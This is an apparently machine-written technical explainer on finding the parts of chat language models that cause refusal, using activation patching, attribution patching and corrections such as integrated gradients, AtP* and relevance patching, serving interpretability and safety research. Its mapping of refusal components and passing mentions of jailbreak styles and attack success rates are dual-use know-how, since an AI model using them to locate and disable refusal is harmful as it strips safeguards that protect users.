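# Locating refusal in language models with attribution patching: methods, findings and reliability

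## Refusal, activation patching and its gradient approximation

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a particular output. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers use it to study refusal, among other behaviours, in which a language model declines to carry out a request. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further into a chat model that follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced the refusals of 13 open chat models to a single direction in each model's internal activity. That finding does not show which parts of the network produce the direction and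 which respond to it.

Locating refusal means identifying the parts of a model that cause it to refuse harmful requests. Many parts behave differently on harmful and harmless requests, if only because the topics differ. Experimenters therefore look for parts where changing the activity changes the reply.

### Why locate it

One reason is auditing, because two models can refuse the same requests by different internal routes, and a test based only on their replies may not tell them apart. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse, each by three different methods on closely matched data, and found that the method changed which parts of the network the refusals depended on. They also argue that this internal structure predicts weaknesses "that standard behavioral evaluation cannot detect". Their evidence is weaker than this claim. They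 link reliance on attention heads to weakness against role play and reworded requests, and reliance on MLP blocks to weakness against encoded text, but they checked both links with a behavioural test, a set of harmful requests in seven styles. The structure fits the failures they saw, but this doesn't show that it would have predicted them.

Repair is the more immediate use. Companies routinely fine-tune chat models on their own medical, legal or coding data, which can weaken refusal even when the data contain nothing harmful. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and undoing such damage. They sort one family of repairs by how much of the model each edit changes, from all the weights down to single neurons and circuits, and note that narrower edits depend more on having located safety correctly. *NeST* (2026) reports a method that retrains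 only groups of safety-relevant neurons. In ten fine-tuned models, it cut the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. This shows that the chosen neurons can carry refusal after retraining, but not that refusal depended on them before.

Where refusal is located in a model may also help explain why it is fragile. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training and found the strongest localised effect in one block of middle layers. Its conclusion links this concentration to how easily later fine-tuning breaks refusal.

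### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP block, a small network of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLP blocks both read from the residual stream, compute something, and add the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

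An activation is the value that any of these parts takes on a particular input. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Nguyen and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks. A fairly coarse search treats these 1,056 components as the candidates. A finer search treats each neuron at each token position as a separate candidate.

### Activation patching

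Suppose a chat model answers the question "How do I kill a wasp?" and refuses "How do I kill a colleague?" The prompts differ in one word. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on the wasp prompt and stores every activation, then runs it on the colleague prompt. During this second run, the experimenter replaces the output of one component, say a head in layer 14, with its stored output from the wasp run and lets the later layers run as usual. If the model is now less likely to refuse, the refusal depended on something in that head's original output. The experimenter then restores the head and repeats the test on the next component.

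An older technique, ablation, sets the component's output to zero. An activation carries many kinds of information, and zeroing it destroys them all. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend substituting a stored activation from a similar prompt because this changes only what differs between the prompts. Both questions above are in English, ask for instructions and contain the word "kill", so a head that detects any of these properties has much the same output in both runs, and patching it has little effect.

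However, the control is weaker when the prompts in a pair differ in more than harmfulness. A prompt about killing a wasp and one about killing a colleague also differ in whether the target is a person, so the results may include a head that merely distinguishes people from insects. Using many pairs on different topics reduces the effect of such incidental differences. Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Even then, the results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, and a jailbreak written in an unusual style may engage other components.

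Patching can run in either direction, and the two directions answer different questions. Putting harmless activity into the harmful run, as above, tests whether the refusal *needs* the component. Researchers call this noising. Putting harmful activity into the harmless run tests whether the component is *enough* to produce a refusal where there was none, and this is denoising. (The literature speaks of "clean" and "corrupted" prompts, where the clean prompt is the one that shows the behaviour under study. For refusal, somewhat confusingly, that is the harmful prompt.)

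Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with logic gates. If either of two heads can trigger refusal alone (an OR gate), noising one head changes nothing because the other still fires, but denoising either head makes the model refuse the harmless prompt. If the model refuses only when both heads fire (an AND gate), noising either head stops the refusal, but denoising one alone has no effect. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss real causes, and which ones it misses depends on how the heads combine, which is what the experiment was meant to discover.

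Positive results from denoising also need careful interpretation, because a late component's stored activation depends on the outputs of earlier components. Patching in that activation may be enough to cause a refusal even if the component only passes on a decision computed ten layers earlier.

### Measuring the change

Patching needs a measure of how strongly the model leans towards refusing. Refusals tend to open with recognisable words, so researchers usually look at the first token of the reply and compare a refusing token, such as "Sorry", with a complying one, such as "Sure". Common measures are the refusing token's probability, its log probability, and the logit difference, which is the refusing token's logit minus the complying token's logit.

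The choice matters more than one might expect. Suppose a simplified model can choose only between those two tokens, and one of its components always adds 2 to the logit difference. The table gives that component's apparent effect from three starting points.

| Logit difference, before and after | Change in logit difference | Change in probability of refusing | Change in log probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
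| −6 to −4 | +2 | +1.6 points | +1.98 |
| −1 to +1 | +2 | +46.2 points | +1.00 |
| +4 to +6 | +2 | +1.6 points | +0.02 |

The component does the same thing in every row. Judged by probability, it looks decisive when refusal and compliance are about equally likely and negligible elsewhere, while its effect on log probability nearly disappears once refusal is almost certain. The bottom row often describes a chat model facing a plainly harmful request. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because each component adds its output to the residual stream, which approximately amounts to adding to the logits.

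The logit difference has its own weakness. Say it stands at +5 on the harmful prompt and −5 on the harmless one. Researchers often rescale the effect of a patch so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the harmful run now behaves like the harmless run:

effect = (patched − harmful) / (harmless − harmful)

A patch that breaks the model and leaves every token equally likely gives a logit difference of 0, and so an effect of 0.5. This can be mistaken for half of the refusal mechanism, but checking the two logits separately will usually reveal the error.

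Refusal also raises a practical difficulty because the reply may not begin with the decision to refuse or comply. Some of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained wrote reasoning before every answer, and the researchers had to remove it before they could identify refusals and compliant answers.

### From exact patches to a gradient

Activation patching requires one run of the model, called a forward pass, for each component and prompt pair. Testing the 1,056 components of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 prompt pairs takes about 270,000 forward passes, which is tedious but possible. Finer searches soon become impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted each neuron of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt. This gave 2.7 billion candidates for a single prompt pair, each needing its own forward pass.

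Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from calculus. Write *m* for the chosen measure, for instance the logit difference. Hold everything else in the harmful run fixed and treat *m* as a function of one component's activation, which is a vector *a*. Let *δ* be the change that a patch would make, that is, the component's activation on the harmless prompt minus its activation on the harmful one. Activation patching measures the true effect:

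m(a + δ) − m(a)

A Taylor expansion writes the same quantity as a series of terms, beginning with a straight-line approximation:

m(a + δ) − m(a) = ∇m(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇m(a) is the gradient, a vector that gives the slope of the measure with respect to each number in the activation, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes themselves change. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

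attribution score = ∇m(a) · δ

In words, multiply each number's change by its slope and add up the products.

In an invented example, a head's output has two numbers. It is (2, 1) on the harmful prompt and (1, 2) on the harmless prompt, so δ = (−1, 1). The logit difference on the harmful prompt is 5, and its gradient with respect to the head's output is (3, −1). The score is 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −4, so attribution patching predicts that the patch would lower the logit difference from 5 to 1, a large loss of refusal.

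To compare this with an exact patch, suppose the rest of the network computes m = ½x² + x − y + 2 from the head's output (x, y). This function has the right value and gradient at (2, 1). At (1, 2) it equals 1.5, so the true effect is −3.5. The estimate overstates the drop by 0.5, which is exactly the second-order term that the method omits. The error is small enough that the head would still rank high.

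A component has a nonzero score only if its output changes between the prompts and the measure responds to that change. If a second head's output goes from (0, 4) to (0, −4) but its gradient is (3, 0), its score is zero because the measure doesn't respond to the second coordinate. A third head with a steep gradient but the same output on both prompts also scores zero. Multiplying the change by the gradient therefore filters out components that detect harm without affecting the reply, as well as components that affect every reply regardless of harm.

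The speedup comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when developers train a network. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, but the algorithm also computes the gradient with respect to every activation as it works back from the output. For each prompt pair, two forward passes, one per prompt, give all the values of δ, and one backward pass on the harmful prompt gives all the gradients. The rest is multiplication, so the number of passes stays the same however many components the search covers. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times for scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards.

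That write-up introduced the method under its current name. It grew out of an unfinished project at the AI company Anthropic, and Nanda shares the credit with the team there. The formula is older. Kramár and colleagues trace the same first-order expansion to work on pruning from 2016 and 2017, in which engineers looked for parts of an image network they could delete with little effect on its performance.

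Attribution patching uses a straight-line approximation, so it works best for small changes. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it agreed well with exact patching for the outputs of individual heads but poorly for the residual stream as a whole. It can also fail on a small component if the gradient at the starting point is nearly zero, a condition called saturation. Some researchers score a patch by KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution moves from the unpatched one. KL divergence is zero before any patch and cannot be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, every gradient there is zero, and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

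### Patching the connections

A list of important components doesn't show how they work together. One head might detect a harmful request and pass the result to an MLP block that promotes "Sorry", or the two might affect the reply independently. To tell these cases apart, researchers patch an edge, the connection from one component to a later one. Only the later component receives the earlier one's output from the other prompt, while the rest of the network receives the original output. Most components can feed into most later ones, so edges far outnumber components. Llama-3.1-8B has more than half a million, even without counting each attention head's query, key and value inputs separately.

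Attribution patching extends to edges at little extra cost. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

(change in u's output) · (gradient of m with respect to v's input)

One backward pass still gives the gradients for every edge because the input to *v* is the sum of what all earlier components have written to the residual stream. A small change to that sum has the same effect whichever component it came from, so all edges into *v* share one gradient, which backpropagation already computes.

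Nanda had already sketched this extension. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned it into an algorithm called edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP scores every edge, averages the absolute scores over many prompt pairs, and keeps the highest-scoring edges as a proposed circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, lists a later refinement that uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points instead of taking it at one.

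Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three simple language tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. On two of them, it recovered those circuits better than ACDC, an established algorithm that removes edges one at a time using exact patches. This is encouraging, though the researchers note that hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard. When they compared EAP's scores with the results of exact patching on one of the tasks, the two agreed only weakly, with an R² of 0.27, so one accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the other. EAP was evidently better at separating important edges from unimportant ones than at estimating the size of their effects.

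### A screen before the exact test

This is close to how the method's originators meant people to use it. Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, to be followed by more rigorous techniques, and Syed and colleagues advise running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. Kramár and colleagues describe ranking components by the absolute size of the estimate, then patching them exactly in that order. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe a similar approach as current practice, with approximations that need little compute for the broad search and direct interventions for a short list.

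When researchers use attribution patching as a screen, missing an important component is worse than overrating one. They can catch an overrated component with the exact patch, which takes one forward pass, but an important component that scores near zero never reaches the short list, so nobody patches it.

Nguyen and colleagues applied this routine to refusal. They first patched whole layers exactly, which is sensible because the gradient estimate handles large activations badly, and kept the five layers with the largest effects. Within those layers they used attribution patching to pick the top five attention heads, then patched these heads and the MLP blocks exactly. They report effects only from the exact patches, and warn that an attribution score can have the wrong sign, making a component that suppresses refusal seem to promote it. They excluded the early layers because they believed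 activity there reflects a concept of harm that the model acquired before safety training. This assumption may well be right, but a search confined to five layers could not have tested it.

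## When the gradient estimate differs from the exact patch

Attribution patching uses the slope at a single point, the unpatched harmful run, so its estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the harmful and harmless activations. The error is easiest to see when refusal is nearly certain and the experimenter measures its probability.

### Near-certain refusals

Take again a simplified model that can choose only between "Sorry" and "Sure". Its probability of refusing depends on the logit difference *d* through the sigmoid function:

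p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). It is steepest at d = 0, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as either reply becomes certain. Suppose that *d* is 8 on a harmful prompt and that patching one head lowers it to −4. The probability of refusing falls from 0.9997 to 0.018, a drop of 0.98, so the refusal clearly depends on this head. But the slope at 8 is only 0.000335, and attribution patching uses that slope for the whole distance:

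0.000335 × (−12) = −0.004

The estimate is less than 1/200 of the true effect. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, derive the same factor for image classifiers and note that it goes to zero as the output probability approaches 1. Switching to the log probability doesn't help here, because its slope, 1 − p, is also about 0.000335. The estimate is again −0.004, while the log probability actually falls by 4.0.

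When the measure is the logit difference, its slope with respect to *d* is 1 everywhere, so the estimate and the true effect are both −12.

On a single prompt, the choice of measure changes the size of the scores but not the order of the components, because by the chain rule every component's score contains the same factor of 0.000335. This may be why Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked components about equally well under each of the three measures they compared on Pythia-12B.

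Averaging over many prompts is riskier. A borderline refusal with d = 0 has a slope of 0.25, so it gets about 750 times the weight of a refusal with d = 8. The averaged map then mostly describes the least certain refusals, which may not be the ones the experimenter wants to study.

The logit difference has its own drawback, because it depends on the choice of the second token. Kramár and colleagues point out that this token may mean little when several continuations are plausible. This is a concern for refusal, since a compliant answer can begin in many ways.

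### Saturation inside the network

The logit difference removes only the softmax at the end of the model, but every attention head also contains one. A head scores each position it can attend to by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which determine how much the head copies from each position.

Suppose a head can attend to two positions in the harmful prompt, and its attention score before the softmax is 6 higher for the word "colleague" than for the other position. The attention weight on "colleague" is then 0.998. Patching in the query from the harmless run makes the score for "colleague" 2 lower than the other, and the weight falls to 0.12. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate for this change of 8 is a fall of 0.02, while the true fall is 0.88.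 A better output metric can't fix this error, because the flat region of the softmax lies between the query and the output.

The same thing happens at the other end of the curve, where a head gives almost no attention to a position that it would attend to after the patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is about 7 for a weight of 0.001.

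Normalisation causes a different kind of error. Before each attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. Doubling the vector therefore doesn't change the block's input, and the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. Kramár and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the harmful run's vector is (1, 0) and the harmless run's vector is (0, 1), the patch changes the output from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gradient estimate includes the increase in the second number but misses the decrease in the first, so it predicts (1, 1). If the first number carried the information that a request was harmful, attribution patching would not show that the patch had removed it.

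Nanda suggests treating the length as a constant when computing gradients. This gives exactly the right answer in the toy example but does worse for small changes. For a patch from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), the ordinary gradient estimate is off by 0.012 and the frozen-length estimate by 0.094. In the toy model, freezing generally helps when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect it to help with patches to the whole residual stream but not with most single heads or neurons, although they did not test this on a real model.

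Some models also cap their logits. Google's Gemma 2 models replace each final logit *x* with 30 × tanh(x/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. The slope of this function falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.42 at x = 30 and 0.07 at x = 60, so even the logit difference can saturate in these models when the raw logits are large. The cap preserves the order of the logits, and an experimenter can avoid the problem by computing the difference from the raw logits.

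Zhang and Wang argue that correcting each nonlinear step separately leaves out most of the error. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole route from the neuron to the output. The whole route's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The comparison covers neurons and doesn't measure how much of the error in attention heads comes from their own softmax.

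### Averaging the slope along the path

If the slope at one point is misleading, an obvious remedy is to take it at several. This is the idea of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to explain a network's output by its inputs. For a patch, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a straight line from the original activation *a* to the replacement a + δ.
2. Place several evenly spaced points on the line and run the model with the activation set to each.
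3. Compute the gradient of the measure at every point and average the results.
4. Multiply the average by δ.

In the saturated refusal, *d* travels from 8 to −4. Dividing this distance into six equal segments and taking the slope of the probability in the middle of each gives:

| Logit difference | Slope of refusal probability |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 0.0452 |
| 1 | 0.1966 |
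| −1 | 0.1966 |
| −3 | 0.0452 |

The slopes average 0.0819. Multiplying this by −12 gives −0.98, which matches the exact patch. The fundamental theorem of calculus says that the average slope over a distance, times the distance, is the total change, so the estimate approaches the exact patch as the number of points grows.

Even a single gradient can improve the estimate if it is taken at a well-chosen point. The slope at the midpoint, d = 2, is 0.105, which gives an estimate of −1.26. This is too large in magnitude, but much closer to the exact effect than −0.004. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports a similar result at the final readout of real models, where gradients at the midpoint came close to the exact effect.

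The guarantee holds only if one component changes while everything else stays fixed, so every component needs its own series of runs. This removes most of attribution patching's speed advantage. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten points per attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, applies integrated gradients to edges without needing separate runs for each one. It moves the model's whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, so a few runs, often five, cover every edge. But at the intermediate points, the gradient for one head comes from a network in which every other component has changed too, so the average is no longer the effect of patching that head alone.

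Flat stretches of the path can also add noise. Miglani and colleagues studied this in image classifiers, where integrated gradients divide the change in output among the pixels. In Inception-v3, the class logit completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path, on average. The remaining 72% barely changed the output, yet it contributed a set of pixel scores about 2.5 times as large as the set from the first 28%. The theorem fixes only the sum of the scores, so large positive and negative scores can cancel. In all three networks they tested, keeping only the steep part of the path made the scores more faithful to the network and less sensitive to small changes in the image.

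*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports flat stretches in GPT-2 Small, where the gradient for one edge stayed close to zero over roughly the first and last fifth of the straight path. The example comes from indirect object identification, a standard test task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Bob reached the park, Bob threw a ball to" with "Ann".

EAP-GP uses the model's response to determine the path. At each point, it takes a small step in the direction that moves the model's output most quickly towards its output with the replacement activation, then repeats. The score is the average gradient over these points, multiplied by the original straight-line difference.

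The researchers judged the resulting circuits by faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains after they replace the activity on every other edge. With 97.5% of edges outside the circuit, the scores and running times on two tasks were:

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Time | Faithfulness, greater-than | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 56.9% | 13 s | 96.3% | 12 s |
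| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 50 s | 97.6% | 44 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 233 s | 99.8% | 211 s |

The paper's headline result is a 17.7-point improvement over EAP-IG on the indirect-object task. The gain was small on other tasks, for instance about 2 points on a test of gender bias. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also ran the method on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and report that it still performed well.

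The explanation for EAP-GP's gain is less convincing than the gain itself. A flat stretch doesn't make an average wrong. The first two points in the earlier table have almost no slope, and the estimate still comes out at −0.98. With only five points, though, losing two to flat stretches leaves three to cover the whole change, and this may be where a better path helps. The theorem also no longer applies to the bent path, because the gradients come from one route and the difference from another. EAP-GP's scores may therefore pick better circuits without being better estimates of exact patches.

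### Saturated attention, cancellation and AtP*

Kramár and colleagues compared the true and estimated ranks of components in Pythia, a family of open base models. They found two common causes of false negatives, meaning important components that receive low scores. They call their corrected method AtP*.

One cause is saturated attention. In Pythia-12B, many of the worst misses were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a great deal. The correction computes this one step exactly. It combines the query from the replacement run with the keys from the original run, applies the softmax, and obtains the true change in the attention weights. The gradient covers only the rest of the network:

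score = (exact change in attention weights) · (gradient of m with respect to attention weights)

In the earlier example, the change in attention to "colleague" becomes −0.88 instead of −0.02. If attending fully to that word adds 3 to the logit difference, the score goes from −0.06 to −2.6.

Keys are harder to correct because each one affects the attention of every later position. The compute needed for a naive calculation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. However, changing one key alters only one score for each query, and the query's other attention weights all scale by the same factor. The researchers use this shortcut to correct all queries and keys with less compute than two forward passes.

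The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the reply directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read its output. Suppose patching a head lowers the logit difference by 3 through the direct path, but a later layer compensates by raising it by 2.5, which is one form of self-repair. The true effect is −0.5, which may well matter. But if the gradient overstates the later layer's compensation by 20%, the two estimated effects cancel and the head scores zero.

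AtP* addresses this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. When it blocks the compensating layer in the example, only the direct part remains, and the estimate is −3. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates from all the passes. In a 32-layer model with one compensating layer, the head's score rises from 0 to about 0.1. This is still well below 0.5, but the head is no longer at the bottom of the ranking.

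The evidence for this explanation is somewhat mixed. Of the three neurons in Pythia-12B that were the most serious misses before GradDrop, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

The main tests covered Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The candidates were either individual neurons or the query, key, value and output of each attention head, at every token position. The prompts included a pair about cities and countries, an indirect-object pair, two unrelated snippets of text, and two sets of 100 and 120 pairs. The researchers counted how many forward passes each method took to find the most important components and confirm them with exact patches.

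Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives, which included patching in random order, patching random subsets, and patching large blocks before searching inside the promising ones. AtP* improved on it, and for attention most of the improvement came from the query-key correction. Performance dropped only somewhat on the unrelated snippets, which suggests the method doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

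GradDrop helped less on larger sets of prompt pairs, because cancellation depends on the prompt and tends to average out. The researchers therefore recommend full AtP* for a single pair, the query-key correction alone for attention heads over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. Most studies of refusal average over many prompts, so the query-key correction alone is probably the relevant recommendation for finding heads.

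These results may not carry over to refusal. Pythia models have had no safety training, and the tests compared only the ranks of the estimates, not their sizes. AtP* also did notably worse on the indirect-object set when the patches ran in the denoising direction, which is the direction used in experiments that induce refusals on harmless prompts. The researchers had no satisfactory explanation for this.

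### Bounding what a screen has missed

Since no correction removes every false negative, Kramár and colleagues also give a way to estimate how large the remaining ones could be. The experimenter first sets aside the highest-scoring components (1,024 in the paper's illustrations). The experimenter then draws many random subsets of the rest, including each component with a small probability such as 1%, and patches each subset in a single forward pass.

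Each component now appears in only some of the subsets. Suppose subsets containing a certain head lower the logit difference by 1.4 on average, and subsets without it lower it by 0.9. The head's effect is then about 0.5. Welch's t-test converts such comparisons into an upper bound, for example 99% confidence that no component outside the short list has an effect larger than 0.6, and using more subsets tightens the bound.

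The check is efficient because each forward pass tests many components together. On sets of many prompt pairs, it took far less compute than running an exact patch for each of 1,024 components on every pair.

The check assumes that effects roughly add up. When components interact, the estimate for a component is off by its total interaction with the others, multiplied by the probability of inclusion. At a probability of 1%, this error is usually small. But the check then bounds only the effects of components patched alone. If two heads can each sustain a refusal without the other, the check would classify both as unimportant.

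### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structure of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with values from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that explains a network's output by passing it backwards through the layers according to fixed rules. Relevance patching needs no more passes than attribution patching.

Relevance patching's rules change how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. For example, GELU, an activation function common in MLP blocks, multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. At *x* = −1, the output is −0.16 and the slope is −0.08. If a patch raises *x* to 0, the output rises by 0.16, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.08, which has the wrong sign. Relevance patching holds the factor Φ(−1) = 0.16 constant and correctly predicts a rise of 0.16. The match is exact only because the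 patch ends at zero. For a patch from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.0, while the rule predicts a rise of 0.32 and the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17, which is a larger error.

Another rule treats the length in the normalisation step as a constant, as Nanda proposed. For models whose MLP blocks multiply two signals together, a third rule halves the result to avoid double-counting.

The researchers compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models. The table shows each method's correlation with exact patching for five of the models, with attribution patching first.

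| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The correlation for the residual stream rose in all eight models. This fits the expectation that freezing the normalisation helps with large patches, though relevance patching changes several things at once. Attribution patching already worked well for attention outputs in most models, so there was less to gain. The experiments did not use the available rule for attention.

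The worrying result is for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the set. Relevance patching improved every figure, but with a correlation of 0.6, many components could be misplaced. This matters because refusal research often studies chat models of about this size. One model is too few to say whether size is the reason for the low correlation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took much less computation. The method's main practical drawback is that users must choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

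### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang instead add back the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. A second backward pass provides the product Hδ, so there is no need to compute all of *H*, which contains a second derivative for every pair of numbers in the activation. In the earlier example of a head whose score was −4 and whose true effect was −3.5, the correction adds the missing 0.5.

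The same correction term can be used to flag unreliable estimates. The reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, so a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In tests on Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were off by that much.

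For the saturated refusal, the reliability score is 6 when probability is the measure, a clear sign that the gradient estimate is unreliable. But the correction only moves the estimate from −0.004 to −0.028, because the curve is nearly flat around the starting point. For such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. Five steps bring the estimate to −1.03, close to the true value of −0.98.

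The tests covered 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. A single correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought the error down to 18%.

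In Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement from taking five steps depended heavily on the task. The error fell from 20% to 3.5% on indirect objects, but only from 53% to 49% on recalling facts. Gemma 2 2B's error on facts also remained high, at 41% after either five corrected steps or ten steps of integrated gradients. Both methods should approach the exact patch as the steps become smaller, so their close agreement with each other but not with the exact patch suggests that something other than curvature causes the remaining error.

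The metric in these tests was the log probability of the correct token, which saturates when the model is confident. Some of the errors might therefore be smaller if the metric were the logit difference.

For example, in a screen of GPT-2 heads on the indirect-object task, attribution patching underestimated the effect of L4H11, a head that detects repeated words, by a factor of 4.4. It ranked the head 27th, although the head's true effect is the seventh largest. The head's reliability score of 1.32 indicated the error, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

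### Learning from a few exact patches

The most recent approach uses exact patches to correct estimates as well as confirm them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that on a given prompt, the errors of many components tend to be in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, exactly patches a small sample of components drawn evenly from the whole ranking, then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. It uses the rest of the budget to exactly patch the highest-scoring components.

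With 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP lowered the average error for neurons in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26% across three tasks, and in Qwen3-32B by 14% to 18%, compared with spending the whole budget on the highest-scoring components. The components sampled for exact patching have to represent the whole ranking. When the researchers took the median error from the top components alone and applied it to the rest, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings.

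Errors also tend to recur for the same component across prompts, so earlier prompts can be used to correct later estimates, but this is riskier. Such corrections cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. A study of refusal would have to check whether corrections learned from one kind of harmful request also work for another.

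It is hard to name a best method from these results because the studies use different components and different standards of success, and a method can do well on one standard and badly on another. For example, GIM aims at faithful edges, but it had larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations when Zhang and Wang scored individual components. Their comparison did not include AtP* or relevance patching. *Whose Effect Is It?*, from November 2026, still cites the adequacy of the first-order estimate as an open problem. None of these comparisons used refusal as the task.

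Checking more components may be the safest way to find the most important ones. Guided-AP lowered the average error, but in Gemma 2 9B, patching the top 256 neurons in each layer already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. A list of 256 would also have included the head L4H11, which ranked 27th. In their study of refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used attribution patching to choose only five heads for exact patching, and a list of five would have missed L4H11.

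## When exact patching also misses a cause: redundancy and self-repair

Integrated gradients and AtP* are designed to bring the gradient estimate closer to the result of an exact patch. This doesn't help when the exact patch is itself misleading. An exact patch changes one component, and the others can still produce the same behaviour, so a component that helps cause a refusal can score zero.

### Two heads that can each cause a refusal

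Suppose two heads each add 6 units of refusal signal on a harmful prompt and none on a harmless one. A later layer caps their sum at 6 units, and the logit difference is the capped sum minus 2. On the harmful prompt, the heads add 12 units, the layer caps this at 6, and the logit difference is 4. On the harmless prompt, it is −2.

Patching one head with its harmless activation lowers the sum from 12 to 6. The later layer's count stays at 6, so the logit difference stays at 4 and the exact effect is zero. The gradient estimate is also zero, because a small change to a sum of 12 doesn't change the count. Both methods therefore suggest that neither head matters. But patching both heads at once lowers the logit difference from 4 to −2, and the model complies.

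In the opposite direction, by contrast, inserting either head's harmful activation into the harmless run raises the logit difference from −2 to 4, which is the full effect of 6. The gradient estimate again matches the patching result, since the slope at a sum of zero is 1.

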